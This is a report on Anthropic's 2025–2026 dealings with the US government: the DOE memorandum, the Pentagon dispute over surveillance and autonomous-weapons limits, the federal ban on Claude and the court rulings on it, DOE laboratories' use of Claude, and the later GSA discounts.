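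How far outsiders can rely on the safeguards depends largely on Anthropic. The company chose to build the classifier, reported the results itself, and could narrow the classifier or switch it off. It can rewrite the usage policy and decides which governments get exceptions. Its memorandum with DOE is not a contract that would prevent these changes. Anthropic could suspend a laboratory's access for breaking the rules, but only if it noticed the violation. DOE has no published procedure for checking how well the filters work.

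Anthropic does not think voluntary measures are enough for the industry. In February 2026, when it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, it complained that there were "no official guardrails in place". One of the goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become a universal practice "backstopped by law".

Independent evaluators could help. In September 2026, Anthropic announced it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on evaluating frontier AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. But Anthropic's summary does not mention the national laboratories, and Accenture is not fully independent of the Genesis Mission, since the Department of Energy lists it among the 24 organisations that signed memorandums.

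In a contract, DOE could also require Anthropic to report error rates, let NNSA test the filters on new prompts, and give notice before changing them. Notice would help scientists too, since a project that depends on one model can stall when a new filter blocks its subject. But a contract would not necessarily make the safeguards stricter, because government customers can also negotiate for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

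## The 2026 federal ban on Claude and Anthropic's other government agreements

Anthropic's memorandum with DOE was the last and loosest of three agreements it made with the federal government in 2025. The other two were with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and GSA, the government's purchasing agency.

### The agreements of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year award of up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*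 (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that can analyse Top Secret documents.

The GSA agreement followed in August. Any agency in the executive, legislative or judicial branch could buy up to a year of Claude for $1, with technical help from Anthropic. The agreement fixed the price, but each agency still had to place its own order. GSA said the price was $1 per agency, though some later press reports put it at $1 per user.

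| | Pentagon | GSA | DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| For whom | The military | Agencies in all three branches | Researchers at the 17 laboratories |
| What Anthropic promised | Two years of work on AI for the department | Claude for $1 per agency, plus technical help | Nothing firm |
| Form | Award with a ceiling of $200 million | Price agreement under which agencies place orders | Memorandum of understanding |

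### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted every version of Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human involvement. The rules for Claude Gov had prohibited both uses since March 2025, before the Pentagon made its award.

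Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for either task. A model searching for one suspect's data might collect far more than anyone intended and break laws that protect civil liberties. In a weapon, a single mistake could kill people, and Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough. Anthropic also saw the limits as part of its identity.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any such say. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, argued that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract permit "any lawful use", so the demand applied to other suppliers too. Michael also told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them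 in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic denied wanting a role in military decisions and said it had offered contract language to that effect.

A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had asked whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. This scenario became the test case, though the two sides gave very different accounts of the conversation. It is a good argument against any limit that requires a phone call, since a missile leaves only minutes to respond. It is a much weaker argument for lifting the limit on surveillance, where there is usually time to ask.

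On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei had already told Michael that he would respect a decision to use another supplier and would help with the handover.

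Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the company complained that the Pentagon's latest compromise contained "legalese" that would let it ignore the safeguards at will.

### The order of 27 February 2026

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and of endangering American troops.

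Trump allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products. O'Brien and Toropin read this as covering only the Pentagon, while Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* applied it to the whole government. The second reading fits the wording better, and it would have let DOE keep using Claude until late August instead of switching it off the day of the directive.

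Hegseth then posted a statement forbidding any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military to do business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would probably have covered some of the contractors that run DOE's laboratories, because they also work for the military. A government lawyer later conceded in court that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

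GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule and its AI testing site the same day. A GSA official also declared the $1 agreement terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. GSA head Edward Forst told FedScoop that the agency rejected "attempts to politicize" national security work. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also moved to drop Claude. The Justice Department defended the wider ban in court, arguing that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for national security reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

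Shortly after the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. If his description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. But Altman also said the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy, so the terms may only restate existing limits.

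Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on 3 March. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from defence work. The Pentagon had never applied one to an American company. Anthropic sued on 9 March and told the court that three nearly signed deals, worth over $180 million in total, had collapsed.

### What happened at DOE

The President's order applied to DOE, although the department was not involved in the dispute. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". DOE has not published the outcome.

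Livermore, which had made Claude available to its whole staff only the summer before, went further and told Anthropic that it was shutting Claude down. At Lawrence Berkeley, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (Van Every, 2026) directed staff on 3 March to the latest guidance on Claude "in light of recent federal direction". The public notice does not state whether staff could keep using it.

The ban applied to DOE for about five weeks. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred 17 federal agencies, including DOE, from carrying out the President's order or keeping in force any instruction based on it. Lin delayed the injunction by seven days to give the government time to seek a stay. The injunction did not require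 anyone to use Claude, and DOE could still drop it for its own reasons, such as price.

In July DOE was using Claude and seemed to have no immediate plans to stop. DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in an interview for FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* that "Claude … everybody wants it." She said DOE was "grandfathered in" because it had bought Claude in 2024, and so had "some time to keep working with it". Trump's post contains no exemption for earlier purchases, so she may have meant the phase-out period, which the injunction had paused.

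FedScoop also reported that the Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories were piloting Claude for coding. This suggests Livermore had turned Claude back on, but the information came from DOE's inventory of AI uses, which may describe use before the shutdown.

| | On record, March to October 2026 | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| DOE headquarters | Staff were using Claude in July | What the review concluded |
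| Livermore | Announced a shutdown after the order; the inventory lists a coding pilot | Whether all 10,000 staff regained access, and when |
| Idaho and Pacific Northwest | The inventory lists coding pilots | Whether they paused in March |
| Berkeley | Sent staff to new guidance on 3 March | What the guidance allowed |
| NNSA | Answered questions about the department's review | Whether its work with Anthropic on the nuclear risk classifier continued |
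| Genesis Mission | Anthropic was contributing to the Consortium by 8 October | Whether DOE ever suspended the December memorandum |

The dispute had a more lasting effect on how DOE buys AI. According to FedScoop, it made the department wary of depending on one supplier. DOE still offers its employees Claude in its internal set of AI tools, but it now offers Google's Gemini too, and in July it was adding OpenAI's models.

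### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

The California case concerned the President's order, Hegseth's post and section 3252 of the military code. Congress passed the section in 2011 to protect sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

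Michael had given the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum, arguing that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could secretly poison Claude's training data, and that the military would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its limits, criticised the department in the press and questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

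Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's closed systems, and Michael did not dispute this. In March, Lin found that the Pentagon had probably broken the law, in part because it had not explained why milder measures would fail. The risk assessment had also come from Michael, who had led many of the negotiations, instead of the intelligence under secretary, as the regulations require. She also found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids.

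The government appealed the injunction, according to the lawyer Mayrell, but Lin reached the same result in her main ruling on 27 August. She held that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin called it "unlawful retaliation". Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, quotes Lin as writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

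The second case concerned section 4713 of the federal procurement code and went directly to the appeals court in Washington. The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April (DRG News, 2026) and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering further review.

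The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Lin looked closely at the government's motive, while Katsas's argument depends on whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. The two judges also seem to have been considering different dangers. Anthropic's evidence in California was about models the Pentagon already had, which the company cannot change. Katsas wrote about how Anthropic might design Claude, and the company does decide how to train each new version.

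The Pentagon's own conduct is good evidence for Lin's conclusion about motive. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei comments on a draft of the usage terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would negotiate with a company he believed might sabotage military systems. But Katsas's concern does not depend on sabotage, because Anthropic openly trains its models to refuse some requests, and a military customer could reasonably worry about which requests the next version will refuse.

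The rulings leave DOE in a different position from the Pentagon:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | All agencies, including DOE | Lin barred DOE and 16 other agencies from enforcing it in March |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | Military contractors | Lin blocked it in March |
| Designation under section 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors, for certain sensitive systems | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
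| Designation under section 4713 | Defence Department work | The appeals court upheld it in September |

The September ruling therefore lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence work, but does not stop DOE from using it. A laboratory might still have to do Pentagon projects without Claude.

DOE's protection against the President's order is less certain than it was in March. The injunction was to last until the case ended or the court ordered otherwise, and press reports of the August ruling do not specify which agencies the final order binds. Weinger expected the government to appeal. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Anthropic and the Pentagon were still fighting at the end of October, with no settlement reported.

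### The model restrictions of June 2026

A separate conflict briefly cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The government was concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company took both models offline worldwide in response.

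Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing such models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available, but Newsday reported that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations.

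These restrictions do not look like a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It is unclear whether any DOE laboratory was using the two Claude models at the time. If one was, it lost access for more than two weeks, regardless of its staff's nationality.

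### New agreements in October 2026

GSA had restored Anthropic to its purchasing schedule after the March injunction, describing this as a return to the situation before 27 February. The $1 agreement was due to end on 30 September, but Anthropic extended it by a month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

Anthropic pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission on 8 October and signed a new agreement with GSA on 27 October. Government customers now get 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, and they pay only for what they use, with no minimum spend. The discount is also open to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and will extend to purchases through cloud providers in the coming months.

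Anthropic put the savings to the government at $1 billion but did not say over how many years. At a 40% discount, that implies customers would pay $1.5 billion for use worth $2.5 billion at list prices. Before the ban, the company had expected its public sector business to bring in several hundred million dollars a year in 2026.

Anthropic also reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold since February. It did not give the number of users, and the starting point may have been low because the product was not yet generally available in February. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the ban did lasting damage to Anthropic's civilian business. HHS, which announced in February that it was disabling Claude, has since given Anthropic an award without competition.

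For agencies that had been paying $1, the new terms are a large price increase. Wilkinson cites warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that usage-based charges are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. A laboratory could quickly have this problem if its scientists let AI agents work through large archives. Anthropic's credits for the Genesis Mission would help the project teams that receive them, but other laboratory staff would have to pay from their own budgets.
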